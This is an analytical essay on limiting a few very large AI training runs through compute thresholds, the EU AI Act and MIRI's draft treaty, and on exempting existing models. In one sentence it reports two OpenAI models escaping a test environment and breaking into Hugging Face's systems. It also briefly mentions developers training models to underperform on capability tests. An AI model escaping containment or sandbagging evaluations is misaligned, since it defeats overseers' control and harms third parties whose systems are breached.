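# Limiting a few frontier AI training runs while leaving AI deployment alone

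## The case for limiting only a few training runs

A narrow limit on AI training restricts a small number of very large training runs and leaves other AI activity free. A training run is a continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters on data, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Under a narrow limit, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and researchers could still train small ones. Runs large enough to produce something far beyond today's systems would be banned or require permission. The most ambitious versions take the form of an international agreement, because a state that restrains only its own developers may fall behind the others. These limits measure a run by the amount of computation it uses. The European Union and the United States have used the same measure in domestic rules, though mainly to decide which developers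 must report and test.

### Training, inference and the FLOP

A frontier AI model consists of a very large number of numerical parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. The first stage, pre-training, has traditionally taken most of the computation. During this stage, the model acquires general knowledge by processing an enormous and varied body of data. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a task, style or domain, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply to a question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

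Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is in effect a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

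GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a real example at larger scale. Its training reportedly took around 25,000 A100 chips and 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that the AI policy publication Transformer cites in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At peak speed, those chips would have performed between 6 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an estimate nearer 2 × 10^25. Such a gap is normal because chips in a big cluster sit idle much of the time until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

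A developer pays for a training run once. By Heim and Koessler's figures, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for a run ten times larger. Those sums leave out staff, experiments and failed attempts. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Inference adds a small cost for each request, and for a popular model the total can exceed the cost of training.

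Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and R&D. The group had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of the company's computing.

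Training a model also needs far more hardware in one place than running it does. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but then run on a cluster of only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to be able to stop frontier development. This difference in hardware matters more to an inspector than the difference in cost, because 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than eight.

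### Four premises

The case for a narrow limit builds on these facts. It has four premises:

1. The gravest dangers come from new models that are more capable than any before them.
2. Such models need very large training runs.
3. Few organisations can carry out such runs.
4. Most economic use of AI comes from running models that already exist.

If all four are true, stopping or slowing a few runs makes AI much safer with little disruption. It holds back the dangerous models, the authorities have only a few organisations to watch, and nearly everyone who earns money from AI or relies on it carries on as before. States also keep most of their freedom of action, since they give up one kind of project rather than a whole industry.

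The claim about new models concerns what Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon have. The standard example is designing a biological weapon. Part of the worry is that such abilities may appear unexpectedly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training FLOP. Some researchers think the underlying improvement is smooth and that all-or-nothing scoring makes it look like a jump. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

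Barnett argues for acting before training, rather than when someone misuses a model, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. Barnett would leave inference on existing models unrestricted because he judges that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. That exemption is sound only if he is right and the models would not become catastrophically dangerous with further training, which also bears on the exemption for fine-tuning.

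The link between danger and very large runs rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These correlations are imperfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they still prefer it to the alternatives. A developer can estimate the compute before a run begins, an outsider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and for a given method nobody can cut it much without getting a worse model. That makes compute harder to game than a dangerous-capability test, which a developer might train a model to do badly on.

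History mostly supports this premise. The compute in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010, and MIRI's model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, hereafter the "MIRI draft agreement"), attributes recent advances "first and foremost" to that growth. Exceptions include MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that needed far less compute than a frontier run. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Supporters of a narrow limit generally leave such specialised tools to other rules.

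The later argument depends on this premise more than on any other. A compute threshold, the number of training FLOP above which a rule applies, makes sense only if larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Dividing thresholds into tiers is a way to cope with the looseness of that relationship. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so a threshold that is safe one year may not be safe the next. This is why there is interest in expiry dates and adjustable thresholds. Inference-time scaling, which gets better results from a trained model by spending more computation on each task, could make dangerous capabilities possible without a large training run. So could distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly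 from post-training and from computation at the time of use.

Few organisations can do these runs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each used the equivalent of between 0.6 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, would take at least 200,000 GPUs. All five developers could have done such a run, but they all belong to American companies, so an international agreement would have to cover developers in other countries too.

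A small number of organisations can still carry out many training runs. Epoch AI notes that a company with a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once, so a low threshold would catch many runs even if only five companies existed. Computing is also getting cheaper. The number of FLOP that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. Exempting small firms doesn't reduce safety if only the largest companies can afford a dangerous run. Falling prices could undermine that premise, and so could distillation, which lets a firm with a modest budget gain some of the capabilities that a larger company paid to develop.

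The case also rests on the claim that existing models provide most of AI's economic value. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people, who could keep using its current models without any new training runs. The exemption for inference is based on this claim. Estimates of a limit's cost test it directly, including how much of today's investment depends on the expectation of better models. Inference-time scaling also complicates the exemption, because the inference it leaves unrestricted could itself make systems more capable.

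Even a narrow ban can limit national freedom of action, because enforcing it can require broad supervision. Barnett's plan bans only training above a threshold. But so that rivals can trust each other to comply, it also moves all but the smaller clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracks the production of new chips, and restricts research that would make the threshold useless. A company running a customer-service chatbot on a large cluster could continue, but its chips would be monitored.

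### Who has argued for it

The best-known early version is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The leading laboratories went on training. The letter contains three of the four premises in some form. It targets the next generation of models, objects to a race to "ever-larger" ones, and leaves existing systems in use. "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general," it said, and it looked forward to a long "AI summer" of enjoying what already existed. It gave no FLOP figure, so it was never quite clear which systems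 would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

Heim and Koessler took up the measurement problem a year later and asked for much less. They would use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out the few models that deserve scrutiny, then determine most of the precautions by testing the models themselves. As a rule of thumb, they add that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. Supporters of a ban can cite their reasons for measuring compute, but Heim and Koessler don't endorse using compute alone to forbid a run.

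A Transformer article defended thresholds in the autumn of 2024, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill that used one. Newsom had asked why regulators should look at computation and cost when they could look at actual risk. The article answered that assessing actual risk requires slow and expensive tests, which every startup with a new model would have to run if there were no filter. A threshold that rose over time would catch only a handful of the largest developers, which can afford the tests. On this view, a crude threshold is the lightest form of regulation available. The article supported using thresholds to decide who gets tested, but opposed using compute alone to decide whether a model may be deployed.

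Treaty drafters have gone further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them forbid training above a threshold, and their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The other four deal with verification and don't specify a threshold.

In 2026 employees and leaders of the AI companies took up the idea of slowing down. In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace "automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. An early copy had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Nolan reported in *More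 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for regulatory capture.

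None of this endorses a training ban. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm it. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones; it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The hardest international agreement he describes is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A speed limit would cap the rate of progress, whereas Barnett's plan caps the size of a training run. Even so, Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same monitoring to slow AI development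 as to stop it.

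## Compute thresholds and tiered obligations

A compute threshold ties a rule to the size of a training run. Lawmakers could instead tie it to capability, risk or spending. A capability threshold covers any model that can do a specified task, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold covers any model whose estimated likelihood and severity of harm pass an agreed level. A spending threshold covers any developer that spends more than a set amount to train a model.

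All these rules aim to reduce risk, but risk is the hardest thing to know in advance. It depends on what a model can do, who will use it and how well society can defend itself, and nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained. Capability tests don't solve this problem because they need a finished model. A developer can train small models and extrapolate from their scores, but the result is only a forecast. Heim and Koessler therefore wouldn't use risk estimates or capability tests as a first filter, though they accept that both track danger better than compute does. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* makes a point about bans that is close to Barnett's, that a test can find a dangerous capability only after somebody has built the model.

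A spending threshold can be applied before a training run begins, because the developer has to budget for the run. But computing keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate a fixed sum would buy ten times as much after about six years. A company that owns its chips also has some freedom in how it calculates the cost of a run.

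A training run's planned compute doesn't change when prices do. It establishes the size of the run and, through scaling laws, roughly how low the model's loss will fall, but not what the model will be able to do.

### Counting the FLOP

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both. One starts from the model. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for a standard model the total is approximately

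C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does on each token: about two operations to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

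Epoch AI puts the training compute for the mid-sized version of Llama 3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that Meta released in 2024, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 630 times a threshold of 10^22 and about six times one of 10^24. It is 63% of 10^25, the level at which the heaviest duties under the EU's AI Act begin, and 6% of 10^26. The MIRI draft agreement would have banned the run. If Meta had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, the run would have crossed the EU level.

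The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One small model in the Commission's guidelines took 370,000 hours of H100 time. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes the chips ran at half their peak, which gives roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them can expose a false declaration.

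People disagree more about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote in 2024. That figure was out of date a year later. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. They would count all computation that directly updates the deployed model's parameters. The Commission also counts the computation used to make private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. It doesn't count safety tests or failed experiments that only teach the researchers something.

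The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. This hardly matters when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, because training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, and 30% is about two months of growth. Under a ban, an error of that size could determine whether a project is legal, so a treaty would need tighter accounting. It would also need access to chip records, because outside estimates are less accurate. When a company publishes nothing, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, and in a check against models with known compute, those estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

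### Why use more than one threshold

Under a single threshold, a run just over the line is treated the same as one a hundred times larger, while one just under it is exempt. Tiered obligations use several thresholds, with stricter requirements at each. An authority can use the lower tiers to collect information about models that are probably harmless, and apply the heaviest requirements to only a few. Putting a run in the wrong tier then has smaller consequences, at least when the right tier is the next one up or down.

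The EU has two thresholds. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and safety duties apply as well. The MIRI draft agreement also has two thresholds, but it prohibits training runs above the higher one.

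### The three bands of the MIRI draft agreement

Under Article IV of the draft, anyone may carry out a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP without oversight. MIRI chose that figure so that hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing wouldn't cross it by accident. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million, so a 10^22 FLOP run would cost roughly $10,000.

A government must report each training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in its territory to an international agency before the run starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, and the government's only remedy is to appeal against excessive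 delay. Once training begins, the agency can ask for saved copies of the model, and it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

MIRI expects the monitors to allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Without this condition, the bands would mean little after a few years of algorithmic progress.

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and sets a separate, lower cap on post-training, but it lets people keep using existing models of any size. The agency's Executive Council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and the draft gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. An exception can permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or make approval the default for runs in the middle band.

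Suppose a weather service wants to train a model on atmospheric data with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the model wouldn't count as general-purpose because it can't generate language, and the provider wouldn't need permission to exclude it. Under the MIRI draft, the run would be illegal until two thirds of the council agreed to allow it. The council would presumably agree, perhaps for weather models as a class, but the draft still relies on diplomats to approve exemptions for harmless specialised models that the EU's test excludes automatically.

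### Why MIRI put the ban below existing models

DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) are both above the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, though neither was the strongest model of its time. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times that threshold. Yet when MIRI explained the thresholds, it said that existing frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

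MIRI's main reason for setting the threshold so low is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Its chief worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the automated AI researcher that might lead to it. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but connecting that loss to real abilities is notoriously hard, so they can't be used alone to work out how many FLOP such systems would take. They also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both have been improving quickly. MIRI acknowledges it is therefore betting that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available when the agreement starts, isn't enough to train a superintelligence.

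MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It had some reason to think the danger might be close. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence of AI speeding up research inside those companies. MIRI also assumed that an agreement would take a year or two to come into force, by which time developers would get more capability from each FLOP.

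This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't justify 10^24 in particular. Someone who doesn't know where the danger begins could use the same reasoning to defend 10^23, or a ban on all training. MIRI acknowledges that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table" and says it isn't tied to these particular numbers.

The low threshold is also harder to justify if the monitors succeed in keeping new algorithms out. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP should then be weaker than the frontier models that people are still allowed to use, so banning it protects nobody directly. The low threshold does provide a margin of safety in case someone has found a better method and hidden it. That margin has some value, but how much depends on how far the world trusts the controls on research.

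A low threshold is also harder to enforce. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP involves something like 100,000 chips and a run of 10^24 about 1,000, and inspectors are much more likely to notice the larger run. The MIRI draft agreement lets any site keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. By MIRI's calculation, these would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. But at the same speed they would pass 10^22 in about a week, so a developer who wanted to avoid the reporting rules could do a run in the lower part of the middle band on unmonitored hardware. The July 2026 version of the MIRI draft agreement still says that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warns that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken it.

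### Duties instead of a ban

The EU's scheme does not forbid any training run for being too large. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

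That notice can come before training. Companies allocate their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually be certain enough to give notice one to three weeks beforehand. The authorities may therefore know that a very large run is coming, but they have no power to refuse it.

A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced despite its training compute. It can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced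 models. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider that ignores its duties could lose the European market, which is a serious penalty. But the penalty applies to supplying a model that already exists, so it comes too late for someone who fears what a stolen or copied model could do.

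The EU's threshold also has a different target from MIRI's. The EU law is meant to cover models with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Commission says this level isn't fixed, so last year's leading model can drop out of the category as the frontier advances. A treaty to prevent superintelligence is meant to address a danger that doesn't recede when other models improve. This difference explains much of the gap between the proposed numbers. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 so that the authorities could concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models. That same year, with much the same evidence about compute, MIRI proposed a threshold a hundred times lower than 10^26.

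### How many models lie above each line

Epoch AI's most detailed list identifies 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might be. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so today's total is certainly higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the following months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

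Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Few are known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it later estimated that Grok 4 had passed it too. The 2025 report expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

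| Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Models known to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: report, approval and monitoring | More than 324 |
| 10^23 | EU: model normally counts as general-purpose | At least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban | Well over 33 |
| 10^25 | EU: safety duties | 33, and possibly 22 more (mid-2025) |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, since revoked: report to the government | 3 |

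These counts cast doubt on the claim that a narrow limit would affect only a few organisations. The 33 models above 10^25 came from twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), but also Huawei, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only a ban at 10^26 or higher would have affected just a handful of runs up to 2025. A ban at 10^24 would leave deployment alone but affect many training runs.

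### Too high or too low

A high threshold may miss the models that matter most, and this has arguably happened already. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Transformer reports that its successor, GPT-5, used less pre-training compute because OpenAI had found that it could get better results more efficiently by focusing on reasoning. A ban on pre-training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed both models but stopped Grok 4, which didn't seem markedly better than GPT-5 despite its much larger run.

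Supporters of a high threshold reasonably reply that regulators can examine only so many models properly, and that a threshold that catches dozens of outdated ones wastes their time. Erben and colleagues add that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate any dangerous model that falls below it. GPT-5 may also have been an exception, since Epoch AI's researchers told Transformer that they expected GPT-6 to need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had built enough data centres. If the ban is international, a treaty aimed only at clusters of 100,000 chips needs much less intrusive inspection, and governments may be more willing to sign it.

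The strongest part of this answer, designating models later, works only for duties. If the EU misses a model at first, it can still add it to its list. A ban is meant to stop certain models from ever being built, so designating them after training is too late. Even if GPT-5 was an exception, that helps little, because a single dangerous model trained below the threshold would be enough to defeat the ban's purpose.

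A low threshold has the opposite fault of covering small models. To illustrate its lower threshold, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. All eight fall in the MIRI draft's middle band, where the developer would have to hand over its code and wait for an international agency to approve the run. The Commission abandoned a lower figure after a public consultation. It had first used examples below 10^23 FLOP, but dropped them because they came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it didn't think the law should cover. A 30-day review with unlimited extensions would burden these groups most.

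MIRI's best reply is that delaying a harmless training run is a less serious mistake than allowing a dangerous one. A university might lose two months waiting for approval, but if someone trains a dangerous model and copies of it spread, nobody can undo that. Ordinary developers could also still build on existing frontier models, which are better than anything they could train for a million dollars.

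That reply is persuasive for the middle band. It is weaker for the ban, because a company that wants to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would face a halt that MIRI says could last decades, rather than a wait of a few weeks. The two-thirds vote could allow an exception for a weather or medical model, but it would be a slow and political process for a firm that just wants a better general model in its own language.

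One way to ease the conflict is to raise the ban to around 10^26 FLOP and extend the permission requirement to every run from 10^24 up to the ban. Few runs would then be forbidden outright, and a model like GPT-5 would still need approval. This would go well beyond the EU's duty to notify, since the agency would need the power to refuse. It would also give the agency the hardest job in the scheme, because it would have to decide before training which of several dozen proposed models were too dangerous, with little to go on besides the developer's forecasts and the number of FLOP.

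## Exempting models that already exist

Grandfathering means exempting what existed before a rule took effect. A training ban needs some such provision because it doesn't settle what happens to models that developers legally trained above the limit before the ban. A law can give people a permanent right to use these models, give their owners a grace period after which the rule applies to old models too, or let the owners keep improving them. Under all three options, the old models stay in service on the day the rule takes effect, but the results are very different a few years later.

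### Permanent use, extra time or continued improvement

The MIRI draft agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP but permanently allow the use of any model, released or not, that was created before the agreement enters into force. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by the middle of 2025.

A run still in progress on that day would gain very little from the exemption. Suppose a run of 10^27 FLOP is half finished. If the half-trained model counts as an existing one, the draft treats all further training as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of what the run still needs. If it doesn't count, the run exceeds the ban threshold and has to stop.

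Someone also has to establish which models are old. The draft requires each state to register its larger chip clusters within 120 days, but not its models. An open-weight model is easy to date because many people hold copies, but a state could secretly train a new private model and pass it off as an old one. One remedy would be to require developers to deposit a digital fingerprint of each model's parameters on the starting day. Inspectors could later check a model against the fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the model itself.

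The EU's AI Act gives existing models extra time to comply. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to the amended text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Newer models had to comply from the start. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, therefore got two extra years, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month later on 7 August, got none.

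Even the 2027 deadline is fairly lenient. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission doesn't expect a provider to retrain an old model, or make it unlearn data, if that isn't feasible. A provider that lacks information about how it trained the model must disclose and justify the gap.

The EU amended Article 111 in July 2026 but did not change this deadline. The main change concerned "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring and education. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets a company that lawfully sold one unit before the high-risk rules apply keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. The regulation calls this a grace period, but it is close to a permanent exemption for most high-risk systems, because only those meant for public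 authorities must comply by a fixed date, August 2030.

In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued that the EU should also exempt every modified version of an exempt model. The firm thought it would be "farcical" if changing a few parameters triggered duties that the original model had escaped. It argued that any line between small and large changes would be arbitrary, and that a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's old model could hardly explain its changes to an architecture that nobody had documented.

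Those are decent arguments when the exemption expires in two years. But the same rule would defeat a permanent ban, because a developer could take an old model, train it with a hundred times the original compute and call the result a new version of it. It is also unclear when an old model becomes a new one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers already update their models' parameters almost weekly. The MIRI draft avoids the question by capping further training of existing models.

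### Why not withdraw the old models?

The most practical reason to exempt existing models is that people depend on them. Businesses have built products around particular models, and withdrawing those models would hurt these businesses immediately. A ban on new training would deprive them only of improvements they don't have yet. Without this exemption, a narrow limit could hardly leave most economic use of AI alone.

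A recall would also fail for many models. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using parameters that developers have already published, though it thinks governments can prevent large modifications, which need a lot of computing power. But OpenAI or Anthropic could switch off a closed model that runs only on hardware the company controls, so exempting closed models is a choice.

Supporters can add that the behaviour of old models is partly known, because millions of people have used them and researchers have had time to find their faults. This is a reason to exempt models that have been in public use for a while, but the MIRI draft would also let a developer finish a model the week before the agreement began, show it to nobody and keep the right to run it forever. The EU counts from the date a model reaches the market, which is a better test if the reason for the exemption is experience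 with the model.

### The rush before the start date

An exemption with a future cut-off rewards anyone who finishes a model in time. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year over the one or two years that MIRI allows for its agreement to take effect, the largest exempt model would have used 5 to 25 times as much compute as the largest one at the start of the talks, even if no developer rushed. A deadline would give developers a reason to move faster and to leave safety testing until afterwards, because a model only has to exist by the cut-off to be exempt.

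How hard companies would rush depends on what they would gain. OpenAI could have had two extra years to comply with the EU's rules by releasing GPT-5 a week earlier, and it didn't. That's only one case, but it suggests that documentation and testing duties don't affect release dates much. Under a permanent ban, a company that rushed could get one of the last frontier models that anyone could legally build, and it's hard to believe that companies would ignore that.

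Under the EU's high-risk rules, a company can beat the deadline more cheaply, because selling a single unit before the cut-off exempts the whole product line. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the EU postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The cut-off for the exemption moved with them, so companies have up to two more years to make that sale.

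A cut-off date in the past removes the incentive to rush. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months later, when it was too late to qualify by hurrying. An AI treaty could likewise exempt only the models that existed on the day governments announced the talks.

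But models trained during the talks would then become illegal to use, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall. Governments could avoid this by halting large runs while they negotiate, but they would first have to agree on the halt, which is most of what they would be negotiating about. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty includes a more modest step that would help, in which the United States and China tell each other about major training runs in advance, so each could at least see if the other was rushing.

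### Incumbents and old power stations

The companies that own exempt models would gain from the ban, because nobody could train a new competitor above 10^24 FLOP. They could charge more, though how much more would depend on how many rivals they have. A dozen developers already have models well above that limit, and some give them away, so ordinary users would probably still have a choice. Customers who need the very best model might have only two or three sellers, and a government could reasonably require those sellers to offer access on equal terms in return for the exemption.

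Economists have studied a similar exemption in American air-pollution law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict standards for new power stations and factories, but exempted many existing ones unless the owner made a major modification. This makes new plants more expensive relative to old ones, so owners have a reason to put off replacing their old plants. Howard Gruenspecht argued in 1982 that strict emission standards for new cars similarly encourage people to keep older, dirtier ones.

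Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue tested the idea in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), using data on 44 American electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment, but that the extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Their study is therefore better evidence that exemptions delay replacement than that they increase pollution.

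The exception for modifications also caused trouble. In 1999 the US government sued several utilities, alleging that they had carried out major work on old coal plants and called it routine maintenance. An AI developer allowed to maintain an old model but not build a new one has the same reason to describe a large upgrade as maintenance.

The finding about delayed replacement applies less well to AI models. A provider might keep selling an old model in Europe until August 2027 to put off the paperwork, but AI companies replace their main models so often that this probably matters little.

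Under a ban, the pollution argument applies only if new models would be safer than old ones as well as more capable. New power stations are usually cleaner than old ones, so the harm comes from keeping the old ones running. Supporters of a training limit, however, fear the new models and want people to stay with the old ones. New models could be safer, because developers may learn to make models more reliable. A ban could then leave the world using models with faults that engineers knew how to fix.

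A power station has a fixed output and eventually wears out, so an exemption for old plants shrinks over time even if lawmakers do nothing. An exemption for old models could grow, because a model's parameters don't wear out and its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for.

### Are existing models safe enough to exempt?

The MIRI draft agreement is based on an August 2025 judgement that existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. MIRI says limiting training would no longer be enough once a model could substantially automate AI development.

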